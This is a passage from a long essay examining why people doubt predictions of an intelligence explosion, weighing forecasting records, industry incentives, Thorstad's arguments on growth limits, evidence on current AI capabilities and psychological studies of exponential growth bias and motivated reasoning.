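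Advocates sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* attributes much scepticism to a fear that machines will displace humanity, and to a wish for the human mind to be too special to copy. Some sceptics may well feel this way, but their motives for believing something don't show whether it is true.

Popular Science has a better objection, which is that believers in the Singularity don't explain how a machine would become intelligent. It compares them to science-fiction writers, who tend to skip that step. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet simply "got smart". In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a forgotten security program slowly grows into a mind, and he explains this in a few paragraphs near the end.

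That was a fair complaint in 2014. It is weaker now, because AI companies use their existing models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and they publish figures on how well this works. Outsiders can therefore examine a mechanism for the beginning of Good's loop. Nobody has yet observed the later part, in which machines go from helping researchers to far exceeding them.

### Earlier forecasts failed

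The record of AI forecasting is bad. Popular Science reports that in 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why today's experts deserve more trust.

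However, if something hasn't happened yet, every prediction that it would have happened by now has failed, even if it will happen tomorrow. The failures are therefore weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. They are much better evidence that eminence in AI did not give forecasters foresight or stop them from being overconfident. That is a reason to spread one's expectations over a wider range of dates, both later and earlier, but not to be confident that superintelligence is far away, because that is also a forecast.

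Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, told *Popular Science* that AI was not "trending towards general AI" at all. He said companies were building better and better specialists, and pointed out that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not play chess or drive a car. Within about a decade, a single model could translate, write programs, explain a medical scan and prove theorems.

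Some recent predictions have done better. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reported that the company had met the goal on time. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A one-year target that a company sets for its own engineers is easier to hit than Simon's twenty-year forecast for the whole world, so this success is weak evidence about the reliability of superintelligence forecasts.

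Simon's chess prediction came true, thirty years late. Predictions that miss their dates weaken the claim that superintelligence will come soon, but hardly weaken the claim that it is possible.

### The people who say it profit from it

Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that outsiders often treat talk of human-level AI as science fiction or "a marketing ploy". AI companies have a financial motive for such talk, because they need enormous sums from investors and few claims attract money as well as the claim that a machine will soon be able to do everything. Warnings about AI could also help their business. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some AI executives of calling for regulation because strict rules would protect them from smaller competitors.

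Listeners should give less weight to testimony from a witness who stands to gain from it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would announce that superintelligence was near if this were true, and a 60% chance if it were false, because the announcement brings in money either way. A listener who initially thought the claim 10% likely should then raise that estimate to only about 14%. If the chances of an outside tester announcing the same thing were 80% and 20%, the listener should instead move to about 31%. The company's announcement should still raise the listener's confidence slightly, so it isn't a reason to doubt the claim.

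Some statements also go against the speaker's interest. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers from faster progress, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and called for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would cost OpenAI sales. Andreessen's theory could explain the call for rules, since a large company can afford to comply with them, but it less easily explains the call for a voluntary slowdown.

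The claim is also older than the industry, and Good and Vinge had no AI products to sell. People outside the companies now measure AI progress themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are increasingly hard to measure. A sceptic who distrusts everything OpenAI says about itself still has to account for results like these.

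### Growth meets limits

Thorstad makes this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become many times more intelligent than people.

He first asks how much growth the claim requires. Advocates usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a human. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, the increase would take twenty years. Most advocates therefore rely on hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite on a particular date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

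Growth like this is rare and tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for a time it fitted a hyperbolic curve. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues drew became infinite on 13 November 2026, but demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that the Singularity is improbable before any specific evidence is considered, and that its advocates need unusually strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

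One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the power of their chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort by the end. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help for long, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

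We can test this with Chalmers's example, in which AI systems design faster chips and the doublings of speed take two years, then one, then six months. If each doubling also needs twice as much research as the last, the extra work cancels out the designers' extra speed, every doubling takes two years, and there is no explosion. If each doubling needs three times as much research, progress slows down, and the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years. The outcome depends on whether the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better.

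Thorstad's own figures for chips suggest that ideas do get harder to find, but much too slowly for this alone to prevent an explosion. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes 21 or 22 doublings. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If the designers' speed also doubled each time, the doublings would take 2 years, then about 1.14, then 0.65, and the whole infinite series would take less than five years.

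Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger, because it gives a reason to doubt that faster designers mean proportionally faster progress. A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Even if AI chip designers think a thousand times faster than humans, someone still has to mine the materials, build the factory and generate the electricity. An intelligence explosion would require AI to remove every such obstacle or find a route to higher intelligence that avoids them.

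Physical limits make some bottlenecks permanent. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and more tightly packed chips are harder to cool. Advocates can answer that when one technology reaches its limit, another often takes over. In Kurzweil's version of this answer, as Fisher and Severini describe it, every technology eventually levels off, but each new one builds on the last and improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Whether that will continue depends partly on how one reads history, and Fisher and Severini think the same is true of much of the dispute about AI.

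Thorstad also doubts that computers become more intelligent in proportion to their speed. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

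Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends a good deal on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its Elo rating grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially, multiplying by about ten each time. Thorstad invites advocates to propose a measure on which intelligence grows exponentially, and this ratio is one. He could fairly reply that scoring ten times as much at chess doesn't make a program ten times as intelligent, but then it isn't clear that Elo points measure intelligence either.

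Thorstad's objections to the positive case for an intelligence explosion are stronger. Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people can design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that Turing is a single example from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

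Bostrom makes a more mathematical case, in which the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If more intelligent systems contribute proportionally more effort and the difficulty stays the same, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that the difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles. Each doubling then makes improvement four times as fast, and intelligence follows the curve 1/(t* − t), as population did in von Foerster's model. Bostrom supports this assumption by imagining that AI had doubled in capability every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with the progress of chips and software. But the effort on chips rose eighteenfold, so the difficulty was increasing.

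As of late 2026, Thorstad's argument looks stronger against claims about superintelligence than against claims about jobs. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its figures on faster coding and experimenting might suggest, and says that people still set its research priorities. Both points fit Thorstad's picture. But his argument is aimed at the claims that superintelligence will arrive fast and that machines will end up enormously more intelligent than people. He grants that roughly human-level machines are possible, so a lay sceptic can't use his argument to conclude that AI will never do her job, or that it won't do so by 2030.

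### The AI I have tried makes mistakes

Most people can't check Bostrom's equations, but they can ask a chatbot a question. If it invents a court case or miscounts the letters in a word, they see the mistake themselves and don't have to take anyone's word for it. It seems reasonable to conclude that a machine that fails at something so simple isn't about to surpass humanity.

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, gave an influential account of why this reasoning goes wrong. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their views too much. They shared videos of the voice version getting questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Meanwhile, people who paid for the newest coding agents watched them finish programming work that would once have taken days or weeks.

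According to Karpathy, paying for a better model would not close the whole gap, because the biggest advances had come in technical fields. Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. Essays and advice are harder to grade this way. Programming also earns the companies more money, so they put more effort into it. Someone who uses AI to write emails may therefore correctly report little change while a programmer, also correctly, reports astonishing progress.

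Axios' *The three realities of AI* divides people into three camps. Doubters know AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures, and don't use everything it can do. Power users run agents around the clock. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading, and want no part of it. The division is a journalist's impression, with no survey data on the size of each camp. It is useful mainly because it separates doubters from resisters, who are opponents rather than sceptics. Showing resisters what AI can do might only harden their opposition.

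Karpathy's explanation has become harder to apply since April, because the leading models now differ mostly on difficult work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top public model, was not appreciably better than the next one down, Claude Opus 5.5, for a thousand household uses. A sceptic who bought the best subscription and asked for recipes would probably learn very little about the state of AI.

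#### Does using AI raise expectations?

Many Americans remain sceptical of AI even as more of them use it, which suggests that their doubt doesn't come mainly from inexperience. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Yet only 16% expected AI to benefit society, while 40% expected it to do harm. Pew researcher Jeffrey Gottfried said that Americans "may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

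Those answers are about whether AI is good for society. The YouGov question about machines becoming more intelligent than people is more relevant to what AI will be able to do. Agreement fell slightly between 2023 and 2026 while use of AI was spreading, so wider use has not made this belief more common. It may still have persuaded some people, if others became more doubtful.

Heavy users are more impressed. Axios cites an Anthropic report in which experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. But people who get good results are more likely to keep going, so their enthusiasm may be as much a cause of their experience as an effect of it. To separate the two, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people a strong AI agent and real work to do with it, then compare their expectations with a control group's.

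AI specialists also misjudge the public's experience of AI. Yam told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that nearly 80% of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of American adults said they did. Experts who assume that everyone has seen what they have seen will find the public's doubt much more puzzling than it is.

#### What the best systems can and cannot do

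Sceptics still have to test their argument against the strongest systems, because predictions of the Singularity don't depend on what last year's free chatbot could do. In mathematics, the strongest systems have gone beyond what people had managed alone. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

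The same systems are still uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on software engineering. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, looking for the mistakes that ordinary users complain about.

The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design and planning research projects, and they require a model to gather context, use tools and cope with the messiness of a real office. In October the two best models averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two newer leading ones. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. In research work the models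 tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings.

Freelance work shows a similar result, with a clearer trend. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks the share of real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, that AI agents complete as well as a paid professional. When the test came out, the best agent managed 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The best AI available would still have disappointed a client about five times out of six, compared with nearly every time a year earlier.

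Sceptics are right that even the best AI systems make mistakes, but it doesn't follow that AI won't surpass people soon. That depends on how quickly the mistakes are disappearing and which ones matter. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at AI research, and they could be good at that while remaining very bad at graphic design.

The most relevant figures therefore come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report of the same name. It estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work,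 and was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they learned to choose tasks that agents are good at, success rates would rise even if the agents stayed the same. But if they grew more ambitious and chose harder tasks, the rates would understate the agents' improvement. Either way, agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. That is far better than a sceptic in 2014 would have thought possible, but machines are still a long way from improving machines in a closed loop.

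Learning what Karpathy's power users know about current AI could correct many lay sceptics' picture of the present, but it wouldn't settle what comes next. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them AI specialists. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human existence. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, such as how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about present facts.

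### Institutions adopt technology slowly

Some sceptics expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. A hospital, for example, does not reorganise every time a better model comes out, because it has contracts, regulators, insurers and staff to consider, and a mistake may kill someone. These sceptics can accept every impressive result in mathematics and still expect daily life in 2035 to look familiar. Many of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave slow adoption as a reason for their modest growth forecasts.

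A lot of current evidence supports this view. Hong and colleagues observe that AI passes new benchmarks every year while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They give three explanations: benchmark designers often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks. Cost also limits AI's economic impact. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that for many tasks Claude Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven across the economy.

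Some adoption is quick. Half of American adults had tried a chatbot within four years of ChatGPT's release. Trying a chatbot is easy, but a firm that wants large gains from AI may have to change who does what and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The best reply is that an intelligence explosion would need only a few AI companies to adopt their own technology, not hospitals or most other institutions, and those companies have adopted it very quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore delay the far-reaching effects of superintelligence without delaying its arrival.

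AI companies do depend on slower institutions for chips, power stations and planning permission, which are the bottlenecks in Thorstad's argument. How much these bottlenecks would slow AI progress depends on how far AI can improve through better software on the machines that companies already own. If better software is enough, superintelligence could arrive before most offices make much use of AI.

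## Why does rapid growth seem implausible?

A world transformed by AI within a few years can seem implausible even to people who know what the best systems can do. One proposed reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a repeatedly doubling quantity becomes. Psychologists have documented this bias for fifty years in number series, savings and epidemics. It is harder to show that it explains doubt about AI, because a sceptic may do the arithmetic correctly but expect the doubling to stop.

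### How people misjudge doubling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every nine months. After six years it has doubled eight times and reached 256. Someone who sees it grow by 1 in the first nine months, and expects it to grow by 1 in each later period, would predict only 9. That prediction is close at first. After eighteen months the quantity is 4 and the prediction is 3, but after three years they are 16 and 5. Half of the final 256 is added in the last nine months.

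A doubling process can look unimportant until shortly before it finishes. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation on attitudes to AI, gives the example of a disease that infects one person on the first day and doubles daily. On day 27 it has reached less than 1% of the world's population, and a week later it has reached everyone. Meikle also describes the project to read the human genome. In 1990 biologists aimed to finish within 15 years, although at the previous year's pace they would have needed ten thousand. They correctly expected computers to get much faster, and finished in 13 years.

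In the classic experiments, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of rapidly growing numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) presents a typical series as a yearly index, which runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, and the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026, which Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find hard to believe.

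People can underestimate exponential growth even when they correctly multiply instead of adding. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) explains that the participants in 1975 multiplied by too small a number. When a series grew by a factor of e^b at each step, they used a factor of roughly αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. For the series above, b is 1, so they multiplied by about 1.2 or 1.3 a year instead of 2.7, which takes 148 to only a few hundred in five years. Participants who worked year by year used the same low multiplier at every step, so they underestimated how fast the numbers were growing.

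Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers that covered the same range, for example 3, 20, 148 or 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Students who saw three numbers gave predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven. The researchers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the gaps between the first few numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same range. People who follow every AI release may also see many small steps, and so expect less growth than people who check every two years. This is only a conjecture, because the students were looking at bare numbers rather than AI progress.

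Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that people underestimate growth much less when told the doubling time than when told the growth rate. An advocate who says "doubles every nine months" should therefore give a more accurate impression than one who says "grows by 152% a year", although the two mean the same thing.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of five recent days in March 2020. The average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. These people were living through the outbreak, and the question was about the past, so they didn't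 need to guess whether the growth would continue.

### Do people underestimate AI for this reason?

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) is the main attempt to connect exponential growth bias with AI. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) summarises the main findings from its two experiments with several hundred Americans. People tended to underestimate AI because of the bias, and they rejected the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

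The same news page has a good example of how badly doubling fits intuition. Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and says the penny would become more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times more. This may just be a mix-up between the names of large numbers, but the error was easy to miss because even the wrong answer was large enough to make the point.

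Meikle's dissertation, an earlier version of this research, reports in detail on six online studies that tested both ideas. In one study, which measured the bias itself, 455 Americans imagined a dollar in a bank account and estimated, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six interest rates, from 10% to 500% a year.

When a dollar grew by 10% a year, 61% of participants guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. The correct sum after 20 years is $6.73, and the median error was $3.73, the error someone would make by adding ten cents a year to reach $3. When the dollar grew by 100% a year, more than nine in ten guessed too low. It becomes about $1.05 million in 20 years, and the median error was about $1.03 million. People thus make larger mistakes when growth is faster or lasts longer, and most versions of the Singularity involve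 growth that is both fast and long-lasting.

In another study, 213 people said in September 2017 when they thought computers or robots would be able to do various tasks, or whether they already could. Most underestimated what machines could already do. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although a program had done it in January 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, but according to Meikle machines had done this in 2016. Between 5% and 15% said machines would never do things that, according to Meikle, they had already done.

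Meikle takes this as a sign of exponential growth bias, but people can also be wrong about the present because they don't read about AI. Much of Meikle's evidence on cancer concerned IBM's Watson, which had proposed the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases at one hospital. Choosing from known treatments is a different task from identifying a cancer. Some participants may also have had a higher standard in mind. One who wrote "2030" might have been thinking of a machine that could replace a specialist.

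In a third study, 388 lay people answered questions from two older surveys of AI experts, and the results were the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. The lay people gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040, while the experts gave even odds by 2045. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the lay median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. Zhang and Dafoe found an even larger gap in the same direction. The public can therefore be very bad at continuing exponential curves and still expect advanced AI sooner than specialists do.

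One reason may be that people don't base their AI forecasts on a growth curve. If they rely on films, news or a general sense that computers improve, errors in judging growth would have little effect on their forecasts. These errors would then matter mainly when an advocate shows them a trend and asks them to extrapolate it.

Self-driving cars show why it is a mistake to treat every late forecast as a bias. Meikle asked 100 people when such cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, told him 2025 or 2030, and described this as more pessimistic than most experts' forecasts. 2025 has passed, and people still drive nearly all the miles.

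### When the conclusion is unwelcome

Motivated reasoning means judging a claim partly by whether one wants it to be true. According to Meikle, most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than they are, and this makes them think it won't happen.

To test this, Meikle let 802 people supply their own assumptions. Half compared computers with humans and half compared them with chimpanzees. They chose which was more intelligent and by what factor (a hundred, a thousand or a million), then how much more intelligent computers become each year (1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%). They then saw what their answers implied after 50 years and rated their agreement with the result on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and chose 50% a year, would see a projection that computers would become about 600,000 times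 more intelligent than humans.

Average agreement was 4.29 when the comparison was with humans and 4.54 when it was with chimpanzees, a small difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 people who chose growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

People resisted a conclusion about their own species slightly more than the same sort of conclusion about chimpanzees. But "rejected" is too strong a word, because 4 was the middle of the scale and even in the human group the average participant leaned towards agreeing with the result.

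Motivated reasoning is only one explanation of the gap. People who distrust a 50-year calculation may ask whether the result sounds believable, and it is easier to believe that a computer will outdo a chimpanzee, whatever they hope. The choice of growth rates may also have caused some of the disagreement. The survey offered no rates between 1% and 25%, so a participant who believed in 10% had to choose one of those two. Over 50 years, growth of 10% a year multiplies a quantity by about 117, while 25% multiplies it by about 70,000. A participant who rounded up would have had good reason to reject the result.

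Meikle's next study varied how attractive the predicted future was. Its 639 participants rated their agreement with four statements about technology, such as one that by 2060 machines would be capable of most tasks people can do today. One group read only this prediction, a second also read that it would free people to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the neutral statements, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

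The unpleasant ending lowered agreement by about 0.4 standard deviations, while the pleasant one had no effect. This fits the idea that people resist bad news about AI, but not the idea that hope makes them more willing to believe in it. The drop could also occur without such resistance, because "Machines will do most tasks, creating mass unemployment" makes a claim about the economy as well as about machines. Someone can accept the claim about machines but doubt the one about unemployment, for the reasons many economists give, and so agree less with the whole statement.

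In the last study, 909 people judged a forecast that machines would either "help humans complete" essentially all jobs, with widespread prosperity, or "replace humans in" them, with widespread poverty. They agreed more with the pleasant version (4.09 against 3.48). But a machine needs less ability to help with a job than to replace the worker, so the pleasant version was also more plausible in itself.

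The forecast's date had surprisingly little effect on whether participants in that study agreed with it. Depending on the growth rate they had read about, the forecast was for the year 4516, 2101 or 2055, and average agreement was 3.99, 3.76 and 3.63 respectively. An extra 2,461 years raised agreement by only about a third of a point, so most people probably weren't paying much attention to the timetable. Meikle also predicted that people would resist fast growth more if the outcome was unwelcome, but the study found no significant evidence of this.

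These experiments are direct evidence that people believe forecasts about AI somewhat less when the forecasts are unpleasant. They don't show that this is a major cause of scepticism. Most Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, although presumably few want it to. Motivated reasoning may have more influence on what people expect for themselves. Meikle cites a Gallup survey in which most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs, but not their own.

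Wishes can influence what advocates believe, too. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias who now works on AI safety, argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as with predictions about AI. Someone who has built a career on the arrival of superintelligence, or hopes that it will cure an illness, has reasons to believe in it that are unrelated to the evidence.

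### Other proposed explanations

#### Expecting progress to slow down

Most people know from learning an instrument, a language or how to drive that beginners improve faster than experts. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2025) studied this expectation that learning slows down. If people think of AI as a learner, they may expect it to make quick gains and then level off. *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024) found a related bias, in which people give too little weight to unexpected events that could speed a trend up, compared with events that could slow it down. The paper suggests that people picture a trend as a moving object, which is easier to slow than to speed up.

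Both ideas could help explain doubt about an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop requires progress to keep getting faster. But the link to AI is an inference. The learning research concerns human skills, and the work on trends discusses subjects such as the climate, share prices and disease. Human learning also slows for reasons that may not apply to machines, since a person has one brain and limited time to practise.

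#### Judging machines by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested another explanation directly on beliefs about AI. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, they found that people judge AI the way they judge other people. When a person fails at something easy, we reasonably conclude that she would fail at something hard. The same reasoning leads people to give up on a capable AI system after it makes a mistake that no sensible human would make.

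This habit mainly affects what people think AI can do now. It could still make fast progress seem implausible, because someone who underestimates current AI will think it has much further to go.

#### Avoiding thoughts of death

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people turn away from warnings about extinction because they avoid thinking about their own deaths. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. On this account, people first pay attention to a message such as "everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

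The evidence cited for this theory comes from other fields, including cancer care and advertising, not from tests of beliefs about AI. The theory also covers only part of the subject. Some people doubt that superintelligence is possible, and superintelligence need not kill anyone. Kurzweil even predicts that the Singularity will overcome death, so a wish to avoid thoughts of dying should make his version more attractive.

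Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a difficult case for their argument. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear war and influenced the public. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that death as a subject did not by itself drive viewers away, and that familiarity with the threat mattered more.

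#### Psychological distance

An event is psychologically distant if it feels remote in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Superintelligence can seem remote in all these ways. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and that people engage less with information they can't connect to their own lives. They infer the second point from memory research, which shows that people recall information better after relating it to themselves.

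As one would expect, a survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that people worried more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. When asked about their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% chose one of the two highest. But the survey measured worry rather than belief, and it did not test whether making AI feel closer would make the Singularity more credible.

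Explaining disbelief in the Singularity by its psychological distance is also partly circular. Low likelihood is one thing that makes an event psychologically distant, so saying that people think the Singularity unlikely because it feels distant may only repeat that they think it unlikely. To avoid this, a study would have to change another kind of distance, such as how relevant the event seems to people's own lives, and then measure belief. Campaigners have used personal stories to reduce distance, but usually to raise concern rather than belief.

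#### It sounds absurd

People often dismiss a claim because it is too unlike anything they know. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that films such as *The Terminator* make an AI takeover seem to belong in fiction, alongside superhero villains, and that scenarios of explosive progress feel unrealistic and are easy to dismiss. They did not test this on beliefs about AI. Few of the sceptics in the Rethink Priorities survey mentioned science fiction, although it may have influenced others without their noticing.

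Meikle uses a thought experiment to show why our sense of what is absurd can mislead us. A woman from the 1700s who travelled 3,000 years into the past would still find people walking and heating their homes with fire. If she travelled only 300 years into the future, she would find aeroplanes, telephones and the internet. For most of history, people who expected the future to resemble the past were right.

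It is reasonable to be suspicious of claims that sound absurd. Most predictions that human life was about to be transformed have been false, and nobody has time to investigate them all. But it is a mistake to keep relying on a first impression after someone has offered specific evidence, because a true claim about an unfamiliar technology can sound as strange as a false one.

#### Too many unfamiliar steps

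Yudkowsky, in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, blames a gap between what the speaker and the listener already know. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who had found a new oasis only had to say where it was, because everybody knew what an oasis was and why water mattered. In such a group, a person who said something with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish. Yudkowsky thinks modern listeners still judge speakers this way, while speakers go back one step in their explanation when they should go back two or more.

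The argument for an intelligence explosion has many steps. A listener has to accept that intelligence doesn't depend on a biological brain, that designing AI is itself an intellectual task, that machines could become better at it than people, and that their improvements would come faster than the problems got harder. An advocate who has accepted all this for years may begin with the last step, which will sound like a wild assertion to a listener who hasn't met the first three.

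Yudkowsky argues for this without experimental evidence, and the account of ancestral life is speculative. Skipping steps plausibly makes an explanation less convincing, but supplying them all might not produce agreement. A careful listener should become less confident as an argument gets longer. If she gives each of four steps a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, she should give the conclusion only about a 66% chance. At 70% a step, the figure falls to 24%. She may therefore understand the whole argument and still think it is probably wrong.

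### Doubting that the growth will continue

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate growth that continues without slowing. Wagenaar and Timmers asked students to predict a later value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". The bank in Meikle's study paid the same interest rate every year for 40 years. Participants who gave low answers were wrong because both questions ruled out a slowdown.

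Nobody can give a sceptic the same assurance about AI. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential take place within limits, so a logistic curve may model them better in the long run. This S-shaped curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one, then levels off below a ceiling.

Limited and unlimited growth are hard to tell apart early on. If the quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles about every nine months has a ceiling of 100, it reaches about 1.98, 3.9 and 7.5 after the first three periods, where unlimited doubling would give 2, 4 and 8. With slightly noisy measurements, nobody could distinguish the two. After six years, the limited version reaches about 72, compared with 256 for unlimited doubling. A forecast that added 1 each period would give 9, which is far too low, but the exponential forecast would be more than three times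 too high.

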